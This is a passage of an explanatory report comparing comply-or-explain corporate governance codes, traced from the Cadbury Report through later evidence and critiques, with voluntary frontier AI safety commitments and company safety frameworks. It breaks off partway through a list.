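# Conditions for voluntary self-regulation: comply-or-explain codes and frontier AI safety commitments

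## How comply-or-explain codes and AI safety commitments work

A comply-or-explain code is a list of recommendations for companies, called provisions. Each company must either follow the provisions or state publicly where it departs from them and why. The published reason for a departure is called an explanation. The method began in British corporate governance, the arrangements through which boards and shareholders direct and control companies, and has since spread widely. In a survey of 49 jurisdictions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2023), 82% had a governance code that used comply-or-explain or something similar.

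Scholars and regulators disagree about what makes comply-or-explain codes work, especially how much the codes depend on investors, courts and regulators that some countries and industries lack. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence because, since 2023, frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public safety promises that the law mostly did not require.

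### The Cadbury Report

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine financial reporting and accountability. Confidence in company accounts was already low, and the scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's businesses added to the pressure. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), usually called the Cadbury Committee, published its report in December 1992 with a short Code of Best Practice attached.

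The committee considered a statutory code but preferred a voluntary one with disclosure. It argued that a statute would impose a minimum standard, and that boards would be more likely to observe its letter than its spirit. Disclosure would let shareholders press for better practice while leaving some room for companies in unusual circumstances. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

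The compulsion came from the Stock Exchange, which intended to make a statement of compliance a continuing obligation of listing. It could enforce this obligation like any other listing duty, if necessary by publishing a formal censure. A monitoring document of November 1994, listed in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Code of best practice*, a page of its Cadbury archive, records that all but one of 631 companies included the statement in their reports. This figure does not show how many of those companies followed the code or gave good reasons for not following it.

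### One annual cycle

A company's board is supposed to supervise the chief executive, and the chair runs the board, so a chief executive who is also the chair largely supervises himself or herself. The Cadbury Committee called this "a considerable concentration of power". It recommended that companies in principle separate the roles, and that where one person holds both, the board should have a strong and independent element. Provision 9 of today's UK Corporate Governance Code, which the FRC maintains, contains the recommendation to separate the roles and a related one that the chair should be independent on appointment.

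The company's annual report must state whether it followed the code. *Improving the Quality of Comply or Explain Reporting*, an earlier FRC guidance paper, sets out what a company must add if it departed from the code: which provisions it did not follow, for how long if the provision is a continuing one, and why. The company in the example would therefore name Provision 9 and explain why one person holds both jobs.

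What counts as a good reason is a matter of guidance. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) has five criteria. The company should

- describe the background;
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative it has chosen;
- consider the risks and what the board is doing about them;
- state whether and when it intends to comply; and
- write all this so that a reader can understand it and find it persuasive.

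One company in the sample for the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) came close to this. It justified having an executive chair by citing the person's experience and strategic value to the business, and described the oversight and division of responsibilities meant to contain the risk. The FRC also collected weak explanations for Provision 9, including a bare statement that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", which gives investors no information about the alternatives or the safeguards.

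Readers then judge the explanation, a job that in the UK falls to shareholders and the market. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, pointed out that no regulatory body was responsible for assessing what companies wrote, and asked whether one should be. The FRC reads a random sample of 100 annual reports each year and publishes findings on their quality, but it is reviewing reporting practice, and its praise for an example does not mean it approves of the company's arrangements.

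Finally, an investor who finds the explanation weak can raise it with the board, vote against the chair's re-election or sell the shares. The Cadbury Committee looked mainly to institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, which hold shares for many people and by 1992 owned most of the shares in quoted companies. It expected the compliance statement to give them "a ready-made agenda" for their dealings with boards. Public authorities have a narrower role. According to the OECD, the FRC's monitoring may lead to enforcement by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. Companies risk this mainly if they fail to make the statement or make a false one. Shareholders deal with explanations that are honest but weak. The following year, the company either appoints a separate chair or explains itself again.

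It is harder to say how much this has changed boardrooms. In the foreword to the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a collection of anniversary essays, the council's chairman, Baroness Hogg, wrote that combining the two roles was common in 1992 and "highly unusual" twenty years later, and she credited the code for the change. But the FRC maintains the code, and she gave no figures and no comparison with companies not covered by it.

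Counts of departures also need careful interpretation. In the FRC's annual samples, the number of companies disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25 in 2025. It rose to 39 in the 2026 review, with departures from Provision 9 still among the most frequent, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Corporate Reporting* (2026). That review was the first under a revised code, so its count is less comparable with the earlier ones. A low count can also mean poor reporting. The FRC found several companies that claimed full compliance while departing from a provision. In a statement accompanying its guidance, FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors, advisers and companies have become suspicious of departures, and that companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

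### The voluntary layer and the binding layer

A company that combines the two posts breaks a rule only if it fails to say so. Companies may choose whether to follow the content of the code, but law or listing rules usually oblige them to report against it. *Corporate Law Update* (2026), from the law firm Macfarlanes, calls compliance with the UK code "technically voluntary" but adds that commercial companies listed in the UK must comply or explain.

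Other authorities have copied the design. In his essay for the FRC collection, the economist Marco Becht describes how the European Union wrote the reporting duty into its accounting law in 2006, requiring companies on regulated markets to publish a corporate governance statement and explain where they depart from their code. In the UK, the FCA recently extended comply-or-explain to sustainability reporting from 2027. Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FCA had first proposed to make part of that disclosure mandatory but dropped that proposal after consultation.

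The chair and chief executive example shows how comply-or-explain differs from its neighbours.

| Arrangement | May one person hold both posts? | What must the company publish? | What is a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rule | No | Whatever the rule specifies | Combining the posts |
| Comply or explain | Yes | The departure and the reasons for it | Silence, or a false statement |
| Apply and explain | Yes, if the company still applies the underlying principle | How it applies the principle | Not applying the principle, or not describing how |
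| Pure pledge | Yes, though a company that promised otherwise breaks its word | Nothing | Nothing the pledge itself can punish |

The OECD counted only three countries that rely on mandatory rules alone. China has a fully binding code, while India and the United States use laws, regulations and listing rules.

"Apply and explain" is easy to confuse with comply-or-explain, but it removes the option of opting out. South Africa's King IV code of 2016 expects companies to apply its principles and to describe the practices through which they do so. The UK uses both methods in one document. Its listing rules put the code's broad principles on an apply-and-explain footing and leave comply-or-explain for the detailed provisions. A company with an executive chair may therefore depart from Provision 9, but it must still show how it applies the principle that a chair exercises objective judgement. (The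 similar phrase "apply or explain", in the Dutch code of 2003 and South Africa's of 2009, keeps the option to depart. Its drafters wanted companies to be able to use that option without embarrassment, and Becht thought the effect debatable.)

A pure pledge is a public promise that no law required the company to make. It has no binding layer, so nobody outside the company can require it to explain how it is keeping the promise.

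### Five supporting conditions

The Cadbury Committee wrote its code for London in 1992 and could assume that much of what the code needed was already in place. The dispute over whether such codes work elsewhere centres on five features of the London setting, which this report calls supporting conditions.

A disclosure market is a securities market in which companies must publish information and investors use it to price shares, vote or sell. It supports the steps of judging explanations and responding to them. Without it, an explanation may have no reader who has both a reason to care and a way to act. Even in a stock market, the response is weaker when a company has a controlling shareholder, an owner with enough votes to outvote the others.

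Legal tradition means the company law and court practice a country has inherited. It affects the first step, because a provision has to fit the boards that the law creates, and the last, because shareholders may need a court to back them. Becht notes that the Cadbury code assumed a single board, whereas a large German company has separate management and supervisory boards, and employees choose half of the supervisory board in the largest firms. A provision on separating the roles of chair and chief executive therefore has less effect there. Keay observes that in Britain, shareholders who want to pursue a claim on the company's behalf need the court's permission, which is seldom easy to get.

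Regulator capacity is the staff, expertise, access to information and legal powers a public body has to check what companies say and do. It allows a regulator to catch missing or false statements at the reporting step and to act at the response step when investors do nothing. Formal powers can matter even when they are rarely used. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026), the FRC reviewed the accounts of 248 entities in 2025/26 as part of its separate work on financial reporting, generally dealt with companies on a voluntary basis, and never used its formal review powers.

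Liability rules determine who can be sued or penalized for a false or misleading statement. They support the reporting step by giving a company a reason to tell the truth about its departures from the code. The Cadbury Committee did little to strengthen these rules. It discussed the Exchange's power of censure and the liability of auditors. Under a then-recent House of Lords ruling, auditors owed a duty of care to the company and its shareholders as a body, but not to individual investors. The Committee recommended leaving that rule unchanged.

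Public reporting links the reporting step to the judging step because anyone can read the company's regular statements and compare each one with the previous year's. A company does not have to be listed on a stock market to report publicly. Large private companies in the UK must also publish a governance statement, and many can use the Wates Principles, a code written for them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies* describes. Journalists, employees and customers can read these statements, though they have no shares to vote.

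### The AI commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

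Those protocols are safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. The first appeared in September 2023, and METR counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

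In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Most of these commitments are voluntary, like the provisions of a comply-or-explain code, but lack the code's binding duty to explain departures. If a company released a model before finishing a test promised in its framework, a Cadbury-type rule would require it to identify the broken promise, state the period of non-compliance and publish its reasons. Without such a rule, the company decides whether to disclose the departure. All twelve frameworks include some form of accountability, such as oversight by the board or third parties, but METR describes these measures as intentions.

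The two systems also differ in who writes the rules. A UK board that dislikes Provision 9 cannot rewrite it and must explain any departure. An AI company writes its own framework, and all twelve frameworks allow for later revision, so the company can change a commitment when a listed company would have to report a departure. Legislators and regulators have started to fill part of this gap with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

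## The case that supporting institutions must come first

The strictest view of comply-or-explain is that a code gets nearly all its force from institutions that existed before it. On this view, a country that copies the code without those institutions lets companies depart from its provisions but adds little to stop them from abusing that freedom. The economist Subrata Sarkar (2015) made this argument in *The Comply-or-Explain approach for enforcing governance norms*. The law professor Bernard Black (2000) had already made a broader argument about stock markets in *The Core Institutions that Support Strong Securities Markets*, and he expanded it in a 2001 article on their legal and institutional preconditions.

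### The person who gains also writes the explanation

Sarkar accepts the usual case for comply-or-explain, which is that one rule does not fit every company. He calls the binding alternative "comply-or-else".

The difficulty is that managers can also use the freedom to depart for their own benefit. A chief executive who also chairs the board has some influence over what the annual report says about the arrangement. No board will write that its chief executive dislikes being questioned. It will write about experience, continuity and knowledge of the business, which is also what an honest board would write. The argument then runs as follows:

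1. Some departures serve the company and others serve its managers.
2. Managers know which kind theirs is, and outsiders mostly do not.
3. Managers write the explanation in both cases.
4. A code therefore does better than a binding rule only if someone outside the company can tell good explanations from bad ones and make the bad ones costly.

The last step matters most, because the two methods need very different amounts of judgement. An official can check in a minute whether one person holds both posts. To decide whether a company has good reasons for combining them, the official would need to know its business, its board and the alternatives it turned down. Under comply-or-explain, the rule-writer doesn't have to foresee every case, but somebody has to assess each one as it comes up. If a country has few people able to do that, a crude rule may work better.

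### Three possible judges

Sarkar considers shareholders, the financial market and the regulator for the job.

Shareholders have an interest in judging explanations well, because a bad departure from the code costs them money. But they also need time to read the explanations, enough knowledge to question them, and votes or legal rights to act on their doubts. For someone with a few hundred shares, the likely gain doesn't justify the time spent reading. Institutional investors have larger stakes and professional staff, but it is unclear whether even British ones police explanations. The problem is worse in companies with a controlling shareholder, who often chose the managers and may share in whatever they gain from the departure. The other shareholders can recognize a poor explanation and still lose every vote. They then have to go to court, which is little help if a decision takes eight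 years.

Investors can penalize a company through the market without winning a vote. If they distrust its explanation, they can sell their shares or offer less for them, and the company then pays more the next time it raises capital. This depends on active trading and on people who compare companies for a living, such as analysts and financial journalists. It also depends on managers caring about the share price. A company that finances itself from profits or from a friendly bank can ignore the market for years. And because a share price reflects everything investors know about a company, managers may never learn that their explanation lowered it.

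The market can also fail in a way that Black describes for shares in general. He starts from the "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's account of why buyers who cannot judge quality drive good sellers away. Investors who cannot tell truthful companies from liars offer less to all of them. Honest companies cannot get a fair price, so they turn to other sources of money. Dishonest ones stay, because worthless shares cost little to produce. Average quality falls, investors lower their offers again, and more honest companies leave. Black calls this a "death spiral", a term from the insurance industry.

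The same reasoning applies to explanations, although Black does not extend it to them. If investors distrust every departure from a code, a company with good reasons gains nothing by stating them, so it may as well follow the provision or claim to. Some British companies already declare full compliance to avoid suspicion, a problem the FRC has acknowledged. If this happens in London, the problem is presumably worse in markets with fewer analysts and weaker courts.

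That leaves the regulator, which needs neither a stake in the company nor a vote. *What Works in Securities Laws?*, a study of securities regulation across countries, sets out the theoretical case for public enforcement, which is that an independent and focused agency could clarify legal duties in advance and impose penalties or bring lawsuits afterwards. However, the study's own tests gave little support to public enforcement and rather more to disclosure and liability rules. A regulator that judges explanations must also be honest and have staff who understand companies well enough to contradict their directors. The regulator is likely to be weakest where it is most needed, because countries that lack capable investors often lack capable regulators too.

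Unlike British regulators, Sarkar's regulator can penalize a company for a poor explanation. The UK leaves honest but weak explanations to shareholders. In Sarkar's model, companies may depart from a provision, but a public official decides whether their reasons are good enough. That model needs a much stronger regulator than the British system, which depends more on investors. A country with a weak regulator and active investors might fail Sarkar's test and still run a British-style code tolerably well.

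### An illustration: when a bad departure pays

A hypothetical example shows why supporters of this position care so much about detection. Suppose a company departs from a provision whenever its private gain is larger than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. "Detection" here means both that someone spots the bad explanation and that the company is penalized for it.

Suppose a departure brings a gain of 10 and, if detected, a penalty of 100. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 5, so the departure is worthwhile. At 10% the expected penalty equals the gain, and at 20% it is 20, so the departure is no longer worthwhile.

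The chance of detection depends on the courts as well as the regulator. If a regulator reads half of all explanations, recognizes half of the bad ones it reads, and makes the penalty stick in 80% of those cases, the chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, and the company complies. If the code and the regulator stay the same but weak courts let the penalty stick in only 20% of cases, the chance drops to 5% and the company departs from the code.

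Raising the penalty to 300 would deter the company, because at a 5% chance of detection the expected penalty is 15. But regulators make mistakes, so a higher penalty can also deter departures that are good for shareholders. Suppose this regulator wrongly punishes 4% of companies with such departures, which are also worth 10. With a penalty of 100, those companies expect to lose 4, so they still depart from the provision. With a penalty of 300, they expect to lose 12, so they comply. Every company then follows the provision, and the code has the same effect as a binding rule but requires more paperwork.

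A critic could also object that the arithmetic treats detection as a chain, in which each link depends on the one before. Investors, journalists and the regulator may instead be separate routes to the same penalty, in which case each one raises the overall chance of a penalty. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of about 14%, which is above the 10% at which departure stops being profitable. Several weak institutions might then deter departures as well as one good one. Whether the routes are independent probably varies between countries. If only a court can impose the penalty, for example, all three routes depend on the court, as they would in a chain.

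### The inverted U

Sarkar concludes that the choice between comply-or-explain and binding rules depends on a country's stage of institutional development. He expects the advantage of comply-or-explain to follow an inverted U, with binding rules better suited to the early and late stages and comply-or-explain to the middle one.

In the early stage, nobody can assess an explanation reliably, so the freedom to depart from the code mostly benefits managers who would abuse it. Everyone has less to judge under a binding rule. By the middle stage, investors, markets and regulators can catch many bad explanations, and companies gain from being able to fit governance to their circumstances.

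Binding rules are less intuitive at the late stage, because explanations would seem to work best in a country where people are excellent at judging them. One possible reason for binding rules is that experience has by then shown which provisions suit nearly everyone. A skilled regulator can also write sensible exceptions into a rule, and good courts can apply them, which leaves less for private explanations to add.

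Of the three countries that rely on mandatory rules alone, supporters of the curve could put China and India at the early end and the United States at the late end. But the UK, which has some of the most developed investors and courts in the world, has kept comply-or-explain for more than thirty years, and many other rich countries use it too. Governments can choose badly, so these choices do not refute a theory about what suits a country. They do mean that the late-stage half of the curve needs evidence, beyond a count of which countries use each approach, that binding rules would perform better in places like Britain.

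Starting with binding rules at an early stage has its own problem, because someone still has to check whether companies follow the rules in substance. Sarkar's later study of large listed companies in India, *Compliance in letter and compliance in spirit* (2016), found high compliance with the letter of binding rules on board and audit committee meetings but low compliance with their spirit. The Cadbury Committee had feared that a statute would produce the same result. Weak institutions, it seems, can lead to bad explanations under comply-or-explain and empty compliance under binding rules. The case for starting with binding rules then depends on empty compliance being less harmful than bad explanations. That may be true of a rule against self-dealing, where even a mechanical check stops some theft, but less true of a rule about how often a committee meets.

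South Africa and Brazil, which Sarkar himself raises, are awkward cases for the theory. Both are emerging economies that have used codes of this kind, although the theory might have suggested binding rules. The natural reply is that national income is the wrong measure of a country's stage. South Africa has a long-established stock exchange and large pension funds, so it could reasonably count as a middle-stage country. Brazil is harder to place because controlling shareholders are common there and litigation is slow. Defenders of the theory could also count Brazil as middle-stage, but they would need a reason other than its use of a code. If a country's stage depends on how its code turned out, no country can contradict the theory, so a fair test would score the institutions before looking at the codes.

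### Black's preconditions

Black asked what a country needs before strangers will buy shares. He considers two things essential. Minority shareholders need good information about the value of the business, and they need confidence that insiders, meaning managers and controlling shareholders, will not cheat them out of most of their investment. He lists 25 institutions that support one or both, and the list can serve as a rough scorecard, although he compiled it for another purpose.

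He then rates how easily each could be borrowed from abroad, from 1 (not feasible) to 5 (easy), with separate ratings for a single company, which might list its shares in New York, and for a whole country. A disclosure code relies on only some of the 25. It depends heavily on the institutions below but has little direct need for others, such as a ban on market manipulation.

| Institution in Black's list | Company | Country | What a disclosure code uses it for |
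|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange with meaningful listing standards | 5 | 3 | Imposing the duty to comply or explain |
| Laws requiring full disclosure | 4 | 3 | Giving readers facts to check the explanation against |
| Ownership disclosure rules | 4 | 3 | Showing whether a controlling shareholder can outvote the readers |
| Financial press and securities analysts | 3 | 2 | Comparing explanations and publicizing bad ones |
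| Independent directors | 3 | 2 | Questioning a departure before the company publishes it |
| Culture of compliance | 2 | 1 | Making boards take provisions seriously when nobody is checking |
| Civil liability for insiders | 2 | 1 | Deterring false statements |
| Honest, sophisticated securities agency | 1 | 1 | Catching missing or false statements |
| Honest, well-functioning courts | 1 | 1 | Backing shareholders and making penalties stick |

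The last column extends Black's argument, which was not about comply-or-explain. It helps to explain why codes spread so easily. A government can copy the text and have its exchange add a listing rule, and these are among the more portable parts of the system. The parts that deter false or self-serving explanations hardly transfer at all. No institution on Black's list scores above 3 for a country, and the average is 2.08, against 3.08 for a single company.

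Black makes a point about copying American securities law that is close to Sarkar's warning about the early stage. He thinks wholesale borrowing would probably fail, partly because the borrowed rules would in some respects be too weak. Official rules can be less strict where market institutions are strong. London could leave a lot to shareholders because of the institutions around its code, and a country that copies the code gets the same lenient rules even if it lacks those institutions.

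Black calls the ratings rough judgements, drawn from his experience of law reform in several countries. He expects almost every reader to disagree with some of them and admits that he wavered himself. The averages therefore summarise one expert's opinion and are not measurements. His subject also differs from Sarkar's. Black was mainly concerned with fraud and theft by insiders and set aside the question of how to make honest managers run a company well, which many code provisions address. A country might have too few safeguards to stop outright looting and still get some use from a code that gets boards to discuss succession.

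His examples are more persuasive than his averages. Russian company law, he writes, had reasonably strong protections against self-dealing, but companies routinely ignored them because hardly anyone enforced them. Well-known international banks and accounting firms sometimes chose to damage their reputations there rather than lose large clients. He also cites Bhattacharya and Daouk, who found that enforced bans on insider trading raised share prices by around 5% and unenforced bans had no effect. This finding is about the best evidence in his article for putting institutions first, because it separates the effect of having a rule from the effect of enforcing it. It does not prove that enforcement caused the difference, since countries that enforce such bans may be better run in other ways.

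Voluntary promises worked no better in his Russian cases. The oil company Noyabrskneftegaz promised in its charter that existing shareholders would have the first right to buy new shares, but then sold shares cheaply to insiders. Minority shareholders sued and gave up after an unfriendly reception in the Russian courts. Vimpelcom, a telephone company, went further and listed in New York under American disclosure rules. Investors paid more for its shares than for those of a comparable company following Russian rules, but much less than for those of an American company with similar prospects. American institutions therefore helped, but they could not make up for the institutions Russia lacked.

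Black considers whether a company could make up for weak supporting institutions by depositing money with a foreign bank, to be paid out if investors win a judgment against it. Suppose the company raises $100 and spends $10 on the share sale. If it deposits a third of the remaining $90, it has $60 to invest, and the $10 expense rises from 10% of the money raised to about 17% of the money it can use. Because the deposit covers only part of what investors could lose, it only partly deters wrongdoing, and investors would still have to prove their case with evidence held in the company's own country. Such arrangements had not developed when Black wrote. He suspected that the gains were too small but conceded that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

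### Causes of success, or features of rich countries

The most damaging objection to this position is that its list of conditions may simply describe rich countries. Black compiled the list by asking what supported strong securities markets, chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom. These countries also have other things that come with wealth, such as good hospitals and reliable trains. Wealth might have produced both their markets and their honest courts and lively financial press. Or the markets might have come first and created investors with enough money at stake to demand better courts. Finding these institutions in countries with successful markets therefore does not show that the institutions came first, or that the markets could not have grown without them.

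Black says that his article does not address whether law or market institutions come first, though he tentatively thinks they develop together and reinforce each other. He also allows that a stock exchange rule reflecting common practice can come before the law. If so, a code might help the other institutions grow, since investors who receive explanations every year have a reason to learn how to interpret them.

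John Coffee (2000), in *Convergence and Its Critics*, challenged the stronger claim that countries without adequate legal protection for minority shareholders are unlikely to develop deep markets with many small owners. He found that share ownership in Europe was nonetheless becoming more dispersed.

Those who think institutions must come first can answer that a code may help institutions grow and still do harm in the meantime, while managers exploit a freedom that nobody can yet police. They can also point out that the argument about who writes the explanation does not depend on comparing countries, only on managers being self-interested and knowing more than their readers. But that argument shows only that a code needs someone who can judge the explanations and respond to them. It does not show that the judge must be a stock market, a court or a well-funded regulator, or that all of them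 must be in place before the code begins.

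## The case that voluntary codes can work before the institutions exist

People who think voluntary codes can work before strong institutions exist agree that somebody outside a company has to judge what it says about itself. But they don't think this requires good courts, a skilled regulator and an active stock market. A code is easy to write, and they think it can improve boards while the institutions around it are still weak. They also think London is the wrong comparison for a country with poor courts and few capable officials. If its government chose a binding rule instead of a code, the same courts and officials would have to enforce it.

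This position needs an answer to Black's "death spiral", in which investors who cannot tell honest companies from dishonest ones pay less for all of them. One possible answer is that some provisions cost a dishonest company more than an honest one. Suppose investors will pay 5 more for a company with independent directors. The directors cost an honest company 1 in fees and time. In a dishonest company, they cost the controlling shareholder 10, because they make it harder for him to drain the company. Only the honest company appoints them, so investors who have learned from the code to look for independent directors can tell the two apart without a court or a regulator.

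The example fails if investors cannot see whether the directors are independent. If a controlling shareholder appoints an old friend at a cost of 1 and calls him independent, the company will look the same to investors as the honest one. The argument therefore works best for provisions that outsiders can check.

### How codes reached countries unlike the UK

Codes have spread to places without London's institutions. *The Emergence of 'Comply or Explain' as a Global Model for Corporate Governance Codes*, a 2022 article in the European Business Law Review, treats this as a puzzle. The Cadbury Code's reliance on flexibility and market discipline fitted earlier trends in British corporate governance, but countries with different systems copied it too. The article tests possible explanations by studying the codes themselves and by leximetrics, which turns the content of legal texts into numbers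 so that researchers can compare countries.

Katelouzou and Siems, in *The Global Diffusion of Stewardship Codes*, name imitation, lobbying by institutional investors and economic pressure among the ways corporate governance rules spread. They add that the UK has long exported its law, especially to former colonies that use common law. A code that foreign pension funds lobbied for has some interested readers from the first day, even where local investors are few, whereas a code that a government adopted simply by imitating its neighbours may have none.

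Countries seem to imitate one another when writing their codes. In *Food for Thought*, an interview, the legal scholar Carsten Gerner-Beuerle says that a country becomes more likely to include a particular mechanism in its code as more countries adopt something similar. Yet the differences between European countries' governance regimes have not shrunk significantly, so countries seem to borrow individual provisions without adopting the same system. When asked how much codes influence practice, he said his research did not cover the question.

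Studies of how codes spread often leave open whether the codes work. A country counts as an adopter once its stock exchange publishes a code, before any company has written an explanation. The code succeeds only if companies then behave differently and shareholders are better off. *Codes of Good Governance*, a review of the research, concludes that codes appear to have generally improved governance in the countries that adopted them, despite being voluntary, but that further reforms are needed. This finding gives some support to the case for voluntary codes, but a government that wants foreign capital may adopt a code, new accounting standards and court reforms within a few years, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

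### Companies that do better than their surroundings

*Good corporate practices in poor corporate governance systems* (Cornelius, 2005) provides some evidence that companies can adopt good practices before strong institutions exist. In several countries, companies on average appeared to follow better practices than the quality of the legal and regulatory environment would suggest. Comparable data on companies in emerging markets were scarce, so Cornelius used survey evidence from the World Economic Forum's *Global Competitiveness Report*. He concluded that good practice inside a company may partly offset weak institutions outside it.

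His other findings support the position less. Legal institutions still played a key role, alongside politics, culture and history, and practices in emerging markets tended to be weaker than in developed ones. A company can also exceed the standards of its home country by relying on another country's institutions, as Vimpelcom did when it listed in New York.

The survey measures opinions, so executives who think well of business and badly of government will rate companies higher than the law even where the two are equally poor. People in different countries may also judge practices by different standards. Because the two ratings do not match perfectly, some countries will always have companies that score higher than their laws would predict, if only because of measurement error. Even if the gap is real, it does not show that a code produced it.

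### A test in 41 countries

The best evidence for this position comes from *Board reforms and firm value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2017), which studied how the value of companies changed after 41 countries reformed their rules on boards. An earlier working paper of the same title (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) covers 32,656 companies between 1990 and 2012, or 196,016 company-years, with one major reform for each country. Most of the reforms dealt with independent directors and auditing, and about a quarter separated the roles of chair and chief executive. The reform was a comply-or-explain code in 22 countries and binding regulation in 19. The line between the two is not always clear. The working paper counts Canada's 2004 reform as regulation, while other researchers call it comply-or-explain, but reclassifying it did not affect the results.

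The measure of value is Tobin's q:

q = (market value of equity + book value of assets − book value of equity) ÷ book value of assets

Investors value a company with a q above 1 at more than the amount recorded in its accounts. The sample average was 1.65. If a reform makes investors less afraid that insiders will take their money, investors should pay more for the shares, and q should rise.

Share prices also rise for reasons unrelated to boards, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose average q goes from 1.50 to 1.65 in a country that reforms, and from 1.50 to 1.58 over the same years in countries that have not. The first rise is 0.15 and the second 0.08, so the design credits the reform with 0.07. The study does this for all the countries at once with a regression:

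q = α + β × Post + controls + fixed effects

Post is 1 once a country's reform is in force and 0 before, so β is the estimated effect. The controls include company size, debt and national income. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries and between industries, as well as shocks that hit every country in the same year.

In the working paper, the coefficient on board reforms (β) was 0.065, or 3.9% of the average q. The coefficient was 0.153 for reforms that covered at least two of the three board topics. In countries below the median on a rule-of-law index, q rose by 7.2%.

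The researchers then analysed codes and binding rules separately. Company values rose after comply-or-explain reforms, and there was little sign that the gain depended on the country's legal institutions. Binding reforms brought no gain on average, though they did better in countries with weak institutions. The result for binding reforms fits the early stage of Sarkar's inverted U, but the result for comply-or-explain reforms contradicts it.

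Some of these findings changed before publication, and the changes affect how much the study can support.

| Question | 2015 working paper | 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Did board reforms raise company values? | Yes, by 3.9% on average | Yes |
| Did codes do better than binding rules? | Yes, and binding rules brought no average gain | Yes, codes brought a larger gain |
| Did separating chair and chief executive help? | Yes | No, the gains came from board and audit committee independence |
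| Did the legal setting matter? | Gains came mainly in countries with weak legal institutions | Gains were similar in civil-law and common-law countries |

Supporters of codes can still cite the published version, which suggests that a country can benefit from a code without British-style common law. But it does not settle whether codes need good courts, because having common law is a poor guide to how quickly or honestly a country's courts work. The chair and chief executive result also counts against the claim that the Cadbury Code's most famous recommendation makes companies more valuable.

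### What the 41-country study can support

The researchers checked their main result in several ways. Values did not rise in the two years before a reform. They found no effect when they tested false reform dates five years before or after the real ones. The gain remained when they left out American companies and when they compared reformed companies with similar British ones.

Other researchers have nonetheless disputed it. When reforms happen at different times, a study can end up using countries that have already reformed as the comparison group, a flaw that Larcker, Wang and Baker explain in *How Much Do We Trust Staggered Difference-in-Differences Estimates?* Suppose every reform raises values by 2 points a year, and Country A reforms in 2001 and Country B in 2004. Both countries gain 2 points in 2004, so comparing B with A gives an effect of zero even though both reforms worked. In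 other cases the estimate can have the wrong sign. The problem is relevant here because every country in the sample had made its major reform by 2007, leaving no unreformed country to compare with in the last years.

The three critics re-analysed the board study with methods meant to avoid this flaw and concluded that most of its results were no longer statistically significant. In *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021), Fauver, Li and colleagues replied that the critics had selectively changed the data and the model, which left their tests too weak to detect an effect. They also reported that their own results remained significant under the newer methods. The average gain is therefore still disputed. The comparison between codes and binding rules is even less certain, because it splits the 41 countries into two smaller groups.

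That comparison has another weakness, which better statistics would not remove. Governments, not companies, chose each country's reform, including whether to use a code or a binding rule. According to a summary of the study by HKUST (2018), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers worked, comply-or-explain generally occurs in countries that need reform more. If so, codes might look better than they are. Suppose bad governance lowers company values by 10% in countries that choose codes and by 4% in countries that choose binding rules, and that either method removes half the loss. Values then rise by about 5% in the first group and 2% in the second, although the two methods work equally well.

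The list of countries does not obviously fit that description, however. The countries with codes include Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Singapore, while those with binding rules include Argentina, Egypt and Indonesia. If governments tend to choose codes where institutions are already good, the larger gain may be weak evidence about countries with worse institutions. At a rough count, eight of the 22 code countries had weaker institutions than the rest: Hungary, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Poland, Thailand and Turkey. Together they supply about 17,100 company-years, less than 9% of the sample and fewer than the UK alone. With so few countries, the study could easily miss a real difference between places with strong institutions and places with weak ones.

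The reason the researchers give for their result also limits how far it extends. Earlier work on international accounting standards found benefits mainly in countries with strong institutions, because those standards leave managers a lot of discretion. Fauver and colleagues expected board reforms to be different because outsiders can easily check whether a company has independent directors or a separate chair. The study did not measure the quality of companies' explanations for not complying, which is much harder to check. It therefore gives some support to the idea that a code can change visible features of boards early on, but doesn't show that weak institutions can police those explanations.

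By contrast, *Board reforms and M&A performance* (2024), an international study of mergers and acquisitions, concluded that board reforms have stronger effects where institutions and investor protection are stronger. It looked at takeovers rather than the everyday value of companies, so both studies could be right. A code might have some effect where institutions are weak and a considerably larger one where they are strong.

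### Commitments as a stepping stone to AI law

Supporters of voluntary AI commitments make a similar argument about time. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, set it out in February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris. He sees voluntary commitments as an early stage in a common process:

1. A company writes its own policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.
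2. Governments and companies agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul.
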